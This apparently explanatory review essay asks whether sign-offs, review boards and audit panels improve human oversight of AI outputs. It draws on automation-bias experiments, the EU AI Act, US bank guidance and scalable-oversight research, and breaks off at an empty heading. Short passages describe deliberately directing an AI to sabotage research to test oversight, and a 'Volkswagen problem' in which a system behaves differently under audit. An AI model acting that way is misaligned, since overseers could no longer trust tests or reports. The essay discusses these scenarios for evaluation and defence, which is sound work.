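# Human Oversight of AI Outputs: Do Review Boards, Audit Panels and Sign-off Procedures Extend Overseers' Judgement?

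## What review boards, audit panels and sign-offs are asked to do

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to check an AI system's outputs and step in when one is wrong or harmful. Hospitals, banks, public agencies and AI companies use it, and regulators increasingly ask for it. Usually, a named person approves the output, a committee discusses it, or an outside group later inspects a sample. These procedures may help overseers (the people responsible for accepting, correcting or rejecting outputs) recognise mistakes they would otherwise miss, but they may also do little more than record that somebody agreed.

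*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a doctor checking a head CT scan in an emergency department as one of its examples. Software analyses the scan for bleeding inside the skull, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that the patient has a haemorrhage. The doctor has to accept or reject the finding quickly. She knows the patient's symptoms and can look at the highlighted regions, but she cannot see why the software gave that probability, and she may have read far fewer scans than a radiologist has. If the software highlights nothing, she has to search the whole image herself to find out whether it missed something, and the record of her approval will look the same whether or not she does.

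### Three procedures

A sign-off is a named person's documented approval, which the organisation requires before anyone uses the output. The person who signs is usually close to the work. She has the output and whatever context she can gather in the time available, and she can stop its use by refusing to sign.

A review board is a group that decides together whether an output or a system is acceptable before it takes effect. In the hospital, this could be several specialists conferring over one difficult scan, or a committee deciding whether the emergency department may run the software. A board's refusal is binding. But its members often work from a file of test results and a recommendation compiled by somebody else, and their view then depends a good deal on what that person chose to include.

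An audit panel is a group outside the work that examines a sample of outputs, or the process behind them, and reports what it finds. It generally does this after people have used the outputs. The senior radiologist in Gaube and colleagues' example, who reviews recorded diagnoses, does a similar job alone and from inside the hospital. Someone with authority must act on a critical report before it stops anything, unless the audit's designers gave the audit that authority. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors at AI companies question researchers about work that AI did for them. A failing grade would halt development of that work until the researchers could explain it.

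The timing of each procedure limits what overseers can notice. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people monitor aggregate results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system if necessary. (They add a compliance layer, which enforces regulations and contracts.) Suppose the scanning software has begun to miss bleeds in elderly patients. A doctor who signs off a few scans per shift is unlikely to see the pattern, while an auditor with six months of diagnoses may well see it, but too late to help the patients in the sample.

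In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for applications of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They found that researchers tend to invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. They also found that researchers had argued for most of the proposed mechanisms but measured few of them.

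### What it means to extend judgement

Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. That seems right as a final test, but harm also depends on how good the AI is. A hospital that buys better software will miss fewer bleeds even if its doctors approve every output without reading it. Isolating the review's own contribution requires two rates.

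The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer or procedure flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs flagged as wrong. Neither rate means much alone, since a doctor who rejects every finding scores 100% on both. A procedure extends people's judgement if, at the same false-alarm rate, it gives them a higher catch rate than their unaided judgement does, which is what they can tell about an output without a procedure, colleagues or tools.

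In a hypothetical example, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers catch 44% of the wrong outputs and flag 10% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 22 | 28 | 50 |
| Correct outputs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 117 | 883 | 1,000 |

The reviewers approve 883 outputs, of which 28, or 3.2%, are wrong, compared with 5% without review. They miss more than half of the errors and raise 95 false alarms, each of which takes up somebody's time or delays a correct result. Fewer than one in five of their flags points to a real mistake.

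More generally, if a share $p$ of outputs is wrong, the catch rate is $c$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then the share of approved outputs that is still wrong is

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

Reviewing changes a lot with the value of $p$. If the system improves until only 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, and the reviewers keep the same two rates, they will catch four or five errors and raise 99 false alarms, so about one flag in 24 will be correct.

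If the same reviewers sit as a board and catch 30 of the 50 errors instead of 22, whether their judgement has improved depends on how many false alarms they raise. If the board raises about 339, it has added nothing, because the reviewers could have got the same result by flagging at random two in every seven of the 883 outputs they had approved. If it raises 95, as before, the eight extra catches are a real gain. Between those figures, the answer depends on how many errors the reviewers would have caught alone if simply told to be more suspicious. A careful experiment therefore measures unaided reviewers at more than one level of caution.

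The comparison also has to involve the same people. Three specialists in brain imaging will probably do better than one emergency doctor, but the specialists might have done better without meeting.

### Why approvals and records do not measure it

Organisations usually also know how many outputs people approved, how often they overrode the system, and whether the file for each decision is complete, but none of these measures can replace the two rates.

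The reviewers in the example flagged 117 outputs, an override rate of 11.7%. A second team that flagged 117 outputs at random would have the same override rate, the same 883 approvals and equally complete paperwork. But it would catch about six errors, and 5% of the outputs it approved would be wrong, the same share as with no review. A change in the override rate doesn't tell us much either, because we would expect the rate to fall if the AI were improving or if the reviewers had stopped reading.

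A similar difficulty has already come up at AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." OpenAI reports how often people have to intervene in its AI agents' tasks. Bodkin and colleagues consider this the closest available proxy for understanding, but point out that it does not distinguish a researcher who understood the code from one who saw a failure and asked for another attempt. They have a similar complaint about ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI under which Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates. Auditors certifying a company under the standard check that management processes exist, but do not examine whether the staff understand the work.

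None of these records include a count of the errors that reviewers missed. The catch rate is the number of errors caught divided by the total number of errors, including those nobody noticed, so calculating it requires another source that shows which outputs were wrong. Sometimes the right answer emerges later, as when another scan or an operation shows whether a patient was bleeding, though these answers come mostly from patients whom doctors had reason to follow up. Otherwise, a tester can insert known mistakes, called planted errors, among ordinary outputs and see whether reviewers catch them without being told which they are. The tester can also calculate the false-alarm rate from how often reviewers flag outputs known to be correct.

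Tests with planted errors also have limits. Their results hold only for mistakes that resemble the planted ones, so a reviewer who spots every swapped digit may still approve a plausible but wrong diagnosis. People who suspect a test may also read more carefully than usual. Still, the method measures the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, which approval records cannot show, and AI companies could apply it to sabotage as well as to honest mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues under which a company would direct an AI system to subvert its research, for instance by spoiling an experiment, and see whether its existing oversight detects this. As Bodkin and colleagues read it, the proposal mainly tests automated monitoring and would provide less evidence about human overseers.

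### Automation bias

A reviewer can miss an error because she could not have recognised it however long she looked, or because she did not look. The second problem is called automation bias, which means relying on an automated system instead of checking for oneself, and so missing its errors or following them.

It has two forms. In an error of omission, the system fails to flag a problem and the person, who has come to expect a warning when something is wrong, misses it too. For example, the software highlights nothing, and the doctor sends home a patient with a small bleed. In an error of commission, the system recommends something wrong and the person goes along with it, perhaps despite contrary evidence in plain view. For example, the software marks a harmless shadow as a haemorrhage, and the doctor orders treatment. Both belong in the table's cell for wrong outputs that reviewers approved.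 The error of commission is easier to guard against, because the doctor only has to examine the spot the software marked. To avoid the error of omission, she has to search the entire image, which is much of the work the software was supposed to save.

Procedures could plausibly do more about overseers who don't check an output than about those who can't tell whether it is right. Bodkin and colleagues cite experimental work from 1996 by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. That gives some reason to think that a required signature can change behaviour, but not that it helps an emergency doctor recognise a bleed that only a specialist would see.

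### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems that it classes as high-risk, a category that includes certain uses in hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine. The requirement is in Article 14. In the official text as of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the Act obliges providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The system must reach the organisation that deploys it in a form that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

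- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

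A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that the two people may come from one or more organisations and that one of them may be the person operating the system. The procedure is closer to a double sign-off than to a review board, because the two need not deliberate. The wording does not settle whether the second person may know the first one's answer.

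Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch, and it calls for awareness of automation bias, which is a weaker condition than resisting it. Much will therefore depend on how authorities test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A provider could satisfy a checklist with a manual, a training course and a stop button, even if nobody had counted the errors that overseers missed.

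None of this is binding yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the starting date is now 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products under Annex I. The original date for the Annex III uses was 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). Some recent work, including Chaturvedi and colleagues' review, still treats that date as current.

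In the United States, bank regulators have had guidance on checking quantitative models since 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern models. It defines models as complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is unenforceable, and banks will not draw supervisory criticism for ignoring it.

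The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that is aimed mostly at generative and agentic systems. ("Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI, following an executive order that autumn.) *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises the framework's two kinds of control: a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, and a human on the loop, who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. For the more consequential uses, examiners may also consider whether these people have enough information, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The framework creates no new requirements for banks.

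The OCC (2026) framework contains a small example of the practice it describes. In a footnote, the OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI, and that the content "has been reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". The footnote does not name the person or describe what the review corrected.

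## Three views of what these procedures achieve

People who disagree about boards, audits and sign-offs usually disagree about why reviewers miss errors. The emergency doctor with the head scan may miss a bleed because she is working alone and in a hurry, under pressure from the hospital to keep the queue moving. If so, a procedure that gives her colleagues, time and some independence should help. A second possibility is that nobody in her position could do the task the hospital gave her, in which case the procedure does little more than add her name to the file. A third is that the problem lies in the form of the software's answer. If a blank result leaves her nothing to check except the entire image, the useful reform is to give her something smaller to check.

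Each diagnosis has its own literature, and the literatures overlap. For example, the legal scholar who makes one of the fullest cases for boards and audits borrows part of the argument from the best-known critic of human oversight.

### Procedures extend judgement

Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute, writing while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, assumes that overseers will fail and sorts their failures into two kinds. Some overseers lack competence and don't understand the system or the subject well enough to notice a mistake. Others have the wrong incentives, perhaps because they are short of time, bored, or keen to please whoever pays them. Both problems affect people who shape a decision before it takes effect, such as a doctor who signs off on it, and people who correct it afterwards, such as an auditor reading system logs.

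Laux takes his remedy from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka observed that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, separate powers and independent courts all presuppose that officials may be incompetent or corrupt, and citizens can afford to trust a government because somebody is checking it. Laux thinks organisations should treat the overseers of AI in the same way, and arrange their work so that the result is sound even if some of them are not. He condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six:

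- justification: the institution gives reasons for using an AI system, and evidence that its form of oversight works;
- periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that none comes to depend on a client;
- collective decisions: several people decide together;
- limited powers: overseers check one another, and none can expand its own remit;
- accountability: people whom a decision harms can appeal or go to court;
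- transparency: the institution publishes how its oversight works and how overseers perform in tests.

The argument for deciding together is that no single overseer knows everything relevant. The emergency doctor knows the patient's symptoms, a radiologist knows what a small bleed looks like, and an engineer knows which scanners confuse the software. Members of a group also have different biases, which may cancel out when the group combines their judgements. Laux cites 2004 work by Lu Hong and Scott Page suggesting that a diverse group can outperform experts under favourable conditions.

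Some arithmetic shows how much pooling could achieve. Suppose that three reviewers each catch 44% of wrong outputs and flag 10% of correct ones, like those in the earlier example, and that their mistakes are independent. If each flags a given kind of output with probability $q$, a majority of the three will flag it with probability $3q^2-2q^3$, and at least one of them will with probability $1-(1-q)^3$. For 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, this gives:

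| Who must flag an output | Wrong outputs caught (of 50) | Correct outputs flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 22 | 95 |
| At least two of three | 21 | 27 |
| Any one of three | 41 | 257 |

Both group rules improve on the lone reviewer. If she withdrew flags at random until only 27 false alarms remained, she would catch about six errors, compared with 21 under majority voting. If she added flags at random until she had raised 257 false alarms, she would catch about 27 errors, compared with 41 under the other rule. But the two rules suit different purposes, and a hospital that fears missed bleeds would be unwise to adopt majority voting. Laux therefore wants organisations to choose decision rules carefully, especially because real groups can polarise or amplify their members' errors. He also objects to the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification. He argues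 that two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgements, so legislators should have required a third if they wanted better judgement and not only a guard against bad motives.

Overseers can pool their judgement without voting. Gaube and colleagues describe dividing oversight within an organisation, so that an operator watches single outputs, a specialist reviews borderline cases, and developers analyse the system's behaviour over time. This gives each person a task that fits what they know.

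Independence matters most when the overseer depends on the organisation she is judging. Laux worries that when AI developers choose their own auditors, the auditors will be lenient in the hope of being hired again. Rotating auditors would help, although a new auditor knows less about the system than her predecessor.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent experts should inspect confidential material at the companies that build the most capable AI and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do with company accounts. The experts would do this on behalf of everyone outside the company, including users, insurers, investors and governments, who need to know whether its claims about safety and security are true. In the paper's view, publishing more information cannot settle this, because many of the details are legitimately confidential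 and take expertise to interpret, and the company's own assurances are not enough because self-checking has gone badly in other industries.

The proposal would give these experts much more access than a typical review board receives. They would see the models' internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. They would disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. The experts would examine the whole company, since a model that passes its tests can still do harm through careless security or internal use before any release. Because a system may change within days, an audit's conclusions would lapse when their assumptions no longer held.

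In a conversation published by the website Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed what they called the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut emissions during it. An auditor who relies on tests that the developer designed and ran could be deceived in a similar way. Outside experts with enough access are more likely to notice such deception than a reviewer who sees only the results.

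The last part of the case is that overseers should be answerable for their decisions. People will probably check more carefully if they may have to defend a decision, and the 1996 experiments on automation bias give this some support. Laux would let people appeal against decisions and, where the law does not already allow it, perhaps sue negligent overseers. He points to Meta's Oversight Board, whose five-member panels hear appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2022 the board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors answerable too, through a body that could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises company auditors in the United States.

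Laux recognises that the case is stronger on overseers' motives than on their ability. He expects every applicable principle to improve overseers' incentives, but is uncertain about the effects on competence and thinks rotation could reduce it. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and want funders to pay for independent checks on the quality of audits. Their paper is mainly a design for institutions that do not yet exist at the scale they want. Brundage runs an institute that promotes such audits, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that already assess AI companies, so they know the practice well but have a stake in it.

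### Procedures record approval

The best-known opposing argument is in Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green surveyed 41 policies on government use of algorithms, which might estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending or a family's need for a social worker. These policies typically let an agency use an algorithm as long as an official considers its advice and can override it.

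This assumes that the official can tell when the advice is wrong. Green concludes from the experimental research that people mostly can't. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and are poor judges of how accurate a particular prediction is. He argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. The official has to form her own view of the case and then work out whether the algorithm's prediction is better. The agency probably adopted the algorithm because it outperforms the staff on average, yet expects those staff to catch its mistakes. Green also doubts that training would enable them to do so.

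Green also thinks human oversight does harm, because the promise of a human overseer makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending, even though the company kept its method secret. The court said that a score could not determine the sentence, and it required written warnings about the software's limits. Judges' discretion was thus part of the court's reason for permitting the scores, but the court did not require evidence that judges can tell a bad score from a good one.

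Oversight also shifts blame to the official overseeing the algorithm. When the algorithm harms somebody, its vendor can say that the software only gave advice, and the agency can say that an official made the decision. Green concludes that oversight policies help both avoid accountability for a system that they, not the official, chose.

His alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, has two stages. First, an agency that wanted to adopt an algorithm would have to justify using one for that decision at all, and show empirically that any human oversight it proposes works. If the evidence didn't exist, the agency would have to produce it, for instance by running experiments in which officials use the algorithm. Second, the public would review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only if the public approved. A public hospital that wanted the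 scanning software would therefore have to show that doctors using it catch enough of its errors before treating their sign-off as a safeguard.

Laux adopts the demand for evidence as part of his principle of justification, but cautions that a test of whether overseers protect fairness may look more conclusive than it is, because people disagree about what makes a decision fair. This problem doesn't arise when an experiment tests whether oversight prevents deaths, since everybody agrees that fewer deaths are better. Green's second stage is also difficult because members of the public, or their representatives, would be judging technical evidence from an agency that wants its system approved. Their position is close to that of the review board that works from somebody else's file. Green's review happens early enough to prevent a bad purchase, but the people doing it need some way to recognise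 weak evidence.

Green criticises only people who review individual decisions, so his argument applies directly to sign-offs and much less to boards or audits. The classic criticism of audits is *The Audit Society* (1997) by Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics. Power wrote about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Inspecting their work directly is slow and takes expertise in each field, so auditors tend to examine an organisation's own system of control. They check whether it has targets and procedures and keeps records of following them. Organisations learn to produce what auditors can examine. Some keep up the paperwork alongside their real work, while others change the work to fit the paperwork.

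Power called audits "rituals of verification" because outsiders can rarely observe whether an audit improved anything, and so take comfort from the fact that it happened. When a scandal hits an organisation with a clean audit, the usual response is to demand more auditing, even though the scandal ought to damage confidence in the method. His description closely fits the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for AI companies' management processes, although he was not writing about AI. His criticism has less force against auditors who examine the work itself, and Brundage and colleagues are asking for auditors to have the access they need to do that.

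The person who signs can end up taking the blame for a system's failures, according to Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist whom Green cites. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator is blamed for what happened, although she had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation. In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took this to mean that the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling water. Accounts of the accident blamed much of it on operator error.

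Elish's argument complicates the case for answerability. The prospect of blame can make somebody check more carefully, but only if checking would show her the problem and she has the power to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Chaturvedi and colleagues similarly point out that organisations cannot explain or correct an output if they have no way of identifying it as wrong.

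Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) present a recent version of the sceptical view in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally in charge but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. The reviewer may lack the time, expertise or underlying evidence, have no authority to stop anything, or have good reason to fear the consequences of doing so. They add that oversight can decay after a good start. If a system is nearly always right, reviewers trust it a little more with each use, and serious failures may be too rare to correct this, so review gradually becomes confirmation.

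Kasneci and Kasneci offer a perspective, with no new data on how common fictional oversight is. They say an organisation could check for it by measuring how long reviewers spend on each case, how many planted errors they detect, and whether their objections ever change the outcome.

This view differs from Green's in an important way. If reviewers fail because they have two minutes per case and no access to the evidence, an organisation can fix the problem by paying for more time and giving them access, as Laux and Brundage would agree. But if the task is beyond them, more time will mostly slow approvals down. Much of the dispute between supporters and critics of oversight procedures is about which of these causes is more common, and critics often cite both without separating them.

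Some financial regulators and people in government share these doubts. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had questioned how useful a human in the loop is for governing AI. They suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more. The OCC's framework for American banks, by contrast, treats a human in the loop as one of its main controls. Holding a bank accountable for its AI's outputs, regardless of who approved them, would keep a junior reviewer from taking the blame for the AI's failures and give the bank a reason to look for better checks, though it would not show which checks work.

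FedScoop's opinion piece *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* argues that American federal agencies should decide before deploying a system who has the power to suspend it and who will answer for its failures. Like the regulators and Green, it focuses on the people who set up the process rather than the person at the end of it.

### Procedures help when they make the work checkable

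Researchers in AI safety encountered the same difficulty in training AI systems. Developers train many systems partly on people's ratings of their outputs, and those ratings become unreliable once the work is too hard for the raters to assess. This problem is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Samuel Bowman and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Researchers working on it focus mainly on training AI and say little about hospital committees. But much of their reasoning also applies to committees, which face the same problem whenever the software draws on more knowledge than its members have.

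It begins with the observation that checking an answer can take far less skill than finding one. Few people could work out in their heads which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to 8,051, but anyone told that the answer is 83 and 97 can confirm it on paper in a minute. In such cases, a person can safely supervise someone or something much better at the task.

Much work does not arrive in a form that allows this. If the scanning software flags nothing, for instance, the doctor still has the whole image to search. But if a second program or a sceptical colleague points to the most likely place for a missed bleed, she can examine that place. She still can't prove that the scan is clear, but this replaces part of a search she does badly with a check she may do well.

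Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei developed this idea furthest in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). One AI system gives an answer and another disputes it. They take turns narrowing the disagreement until they reach a point small enough for a human to judge, and that judgement settles the debate.

Suppose a long report's conclusion rests on ten claims, each of which rests on ten smaller claims, each of which rests on ten facts. The conclusion holds only if all 1,000 facts are true. An overseer reading the report alone would have to check every one. In a debate, the critic picks one of the ten claims, then one of the smaller claims beneath it, then a single fact, and the overseer checks only that fact. If the conclusion is false, at least one fact is false, and a good enough critic will lead her to it. If all the facts are true, any fact the critic picks will pass her check. In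 general, with $b$ branches at each of $d$ levels, the overseer checks one item instead of $b^d$.

Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge who can only carry out short calculations can settle any problem in the class NP if she receives one piece of evidence for an answer. If she instead listens to a debate between two perfect opponents, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, which mathematicians believe is a much larger class. The extra power comes from the debaters, who do the searching, while the judge's own task stays small.

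The result depends on conditions that may not hold for real overseers. The critic must be able to find the flaw and have a reason to reveal it. The disagreement must also come down to a small question that the judge answers correctly, because a debater who misleads her on one fact wins the whole argument. Whether a report's figures match its sources can be broken down in this way, but whether an operation is worth the risks for a frail patient probably can't be, at least not without losing something important.

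This differs from adding reviewers, which leaves each reviewer's task unchanged. In the example above, reviewers caught 22 of 50 errors. Every error may have been equally hard, with a 44% chance of being caught. Or 25 of the errors may have been of a kind that reviewers recognise 88% of the time, and the other 25 of a kind that they can't recognise at all. A single reviewer would catch 22 in either case. If three reviewers checked the work and a flag from any one of them was enough, they would catch 41 in the first case. In the second they would catch 25, apart from a few lucky guesses, and more reviewers would add nothing. An aid that let reviewers recognise the second kind of error half the time would help a single reviewer catch another 12 or 13.

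The premise that checking is easier than doing seems to contradict Green, who thinks judging a prediction is harder than making one. They may both be right, but about different kinds of work. A prediction that a defendant will reoffend has no parts that an official can test, and nobody learns whether it was correct until long after the judge has passed sentence. An official can immediately test a calculation, a computer program or a summary that cites its sources. If so, oversight should work much better for some kinds of output than for others, even with the same procedure and equally conscientious staff.

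Boards and sign-offs can still be useful on this view. A board might require the author of a report to link every claim to a passage in a source, as Kasneci and Kasneci recommend for AI systems that make factual claims. It could then divide the links among its members and ask each member to look for any passage that doesn't support its claim. Another board might read the same report, discuss it and vote. Both boards would have equally long minutes, but only the first would have made the report easier to check. Laux accepts that people may need AI's help to oversee complex systems, and wants institutions to disclose when they use it.

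### What each view predicts

Few of these authors state testable predictions, but their arguments imply different results. Everyone expects a hurried reviewer with no access to the evidence to miss many errors, so a poor result for that kind of sign-off would not help to choose between the three views. A finding that two readers catch more errors than one would not help much either, unless the study also reports false alarms and shows what kinds of error the second reader found.

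Studies of well-resourced reviewers would provide more useful evidence. If people with enough time, relevant expertise and real authority still approve most wrong outputs, that would support Green's pessimism over the milder complaint about fictional oversight. If a panel reliably catches errors that none of its members could recognise alone, and nobody has broken the work into smaller checks, pooling judgement achieves more than researchers on scalable oversight would expect.

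| Question | If procedures extend judgement | If procedures record approval | If procedures help only by making work checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much is one reviewer's sign-off worth? | A fair amount, when she has time and training and must answer for mistakes | Very little; it mainly settles who takes the blame | A lot for errors she can check against something, almost nothing for the rest |
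| Does a second reviewer or a panel catch what the first missed? | Yes, if members know different things and form their views independently | Seldom; they defer to the AI or to each other | Yes for errors that one of them could recognise, no for others |
| Can a panel judge work that none of its members could check alone? | Yes, by combining partial knowledge | No; it approves the file in front of it | Only if someone divides the work into parts that members can check |
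| Does review keep up with the volume of AI output? | Yes, with enough staff or well-chosen samples | Approvals do, because people read less | Only if each check becomes quicker or covers more |
| What do audit panels find? | Serious failures, given access, expertise and independence | Mostly gaps in paperwork and process | Failures for which auditors have a test they can trust |
| Do aids and changed procedures make reviewers more accurate? | Yes, and time and independence matter as much as tools | Not much; people come to rely on the aid as they did on the AI | Yes, if the aid narrows what people have to check, and by more than extra reviewers would |

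## How much one reviewer's sign-off is worth

A sign-off is worth something only if the person signing would have noticed a mistake. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with planted errors. Few of these experiments involve a sign-off, but they measure the judgement that a sign-off relies on.

### How many errors people catch

One of the oldest of these experiments also has one of the clearest comparisons with unaided judgement. In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka describes 80 students using a computer flight simulation. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction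 for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

Of the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 and students without it missed 0.18, so they caught 59% and 97% respectively. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% for the aided students, which doesn't fit the reported average.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a look at the gauges or map would have shown the mistake. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

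The aided students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. Lack of ability can't explain the aided students' errors, since the unaided students caught almost everything. Blind faith in the aid doesn't explain them either, since the aided students underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

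Even so, the aided students did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the unaided students, because the aid helped them with the 88 events it handled correctly. On the other 12, they got about 5.6 right, compared with about 11.8 for the unaided students. If students behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have to fail on about one event in five before they did better without it.

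A hospital that saw this pattern in its scanning software would have good reason to keep the software, but much less reason to rely on the doctor's sign-off to catch its mistakes, because people did worse with the software than without it when it was wrong.

Skitka's students had little training and nothing at stake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on work they were qualified to do. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

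| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column gives a false-alarm rate, because a radiologist who departs from a correct suggestion must end up with the wrong rating. The inexperienced group overruled about 20% of correct suggestions. Their catch rate is harder to determine, because a radiologist can reject a wrong category and then pick another wrong one. But they reached the right answer for only 20% of the wrong suggestions, so they were about as likely to overrule a correct suggestion as to correct a wrong one. The very experienced radiologists did much better, correcting 46% of wrong suggestions and overruling 18% of correct ones, but they still left more than half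 of the errors uncorrected.

These figures don't carry over directly to a hospital. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they attribute to AI, not how they use a real product. The 10 correct suggestions at the start were there to establish the system's credibility. Dratsch and colleagues also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so we can't tell from the drop how many of the 12 mammograms the same radiologists would have got right by themselves.

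In another experiment, researchers tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms, according to AuntMinnie's trade-press report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. When the AI wrongly cleared an image that contained a cancer, the median share of cancers that the radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which seems to explain at least part of these errors of omission.

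In one small study, an AI's false alarms swayed inexperienced readers but didn't sway very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers examine 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI findings and once without. Some of the AI's findings wrongly marked harmless features as aneurysms. In those cases, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only seven with it. For very experienced readers, the number was 19 both times. Each group contributed only 30 such readings, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune, and the experts in Dratsch's study clearly weren't.

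Skilled readers may also lose more by relying on an aid. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, summarise an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of older software that marked suspicious features. With its help, the least discriminating readers found 1.6 percentage points more, while the six most discriminating readers found 14.5 points less. An aid that outperforms weak readers can still be less accurate than a strong reader, who then becomes less accurate by relying on it.

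### What reviewers do with their doubts

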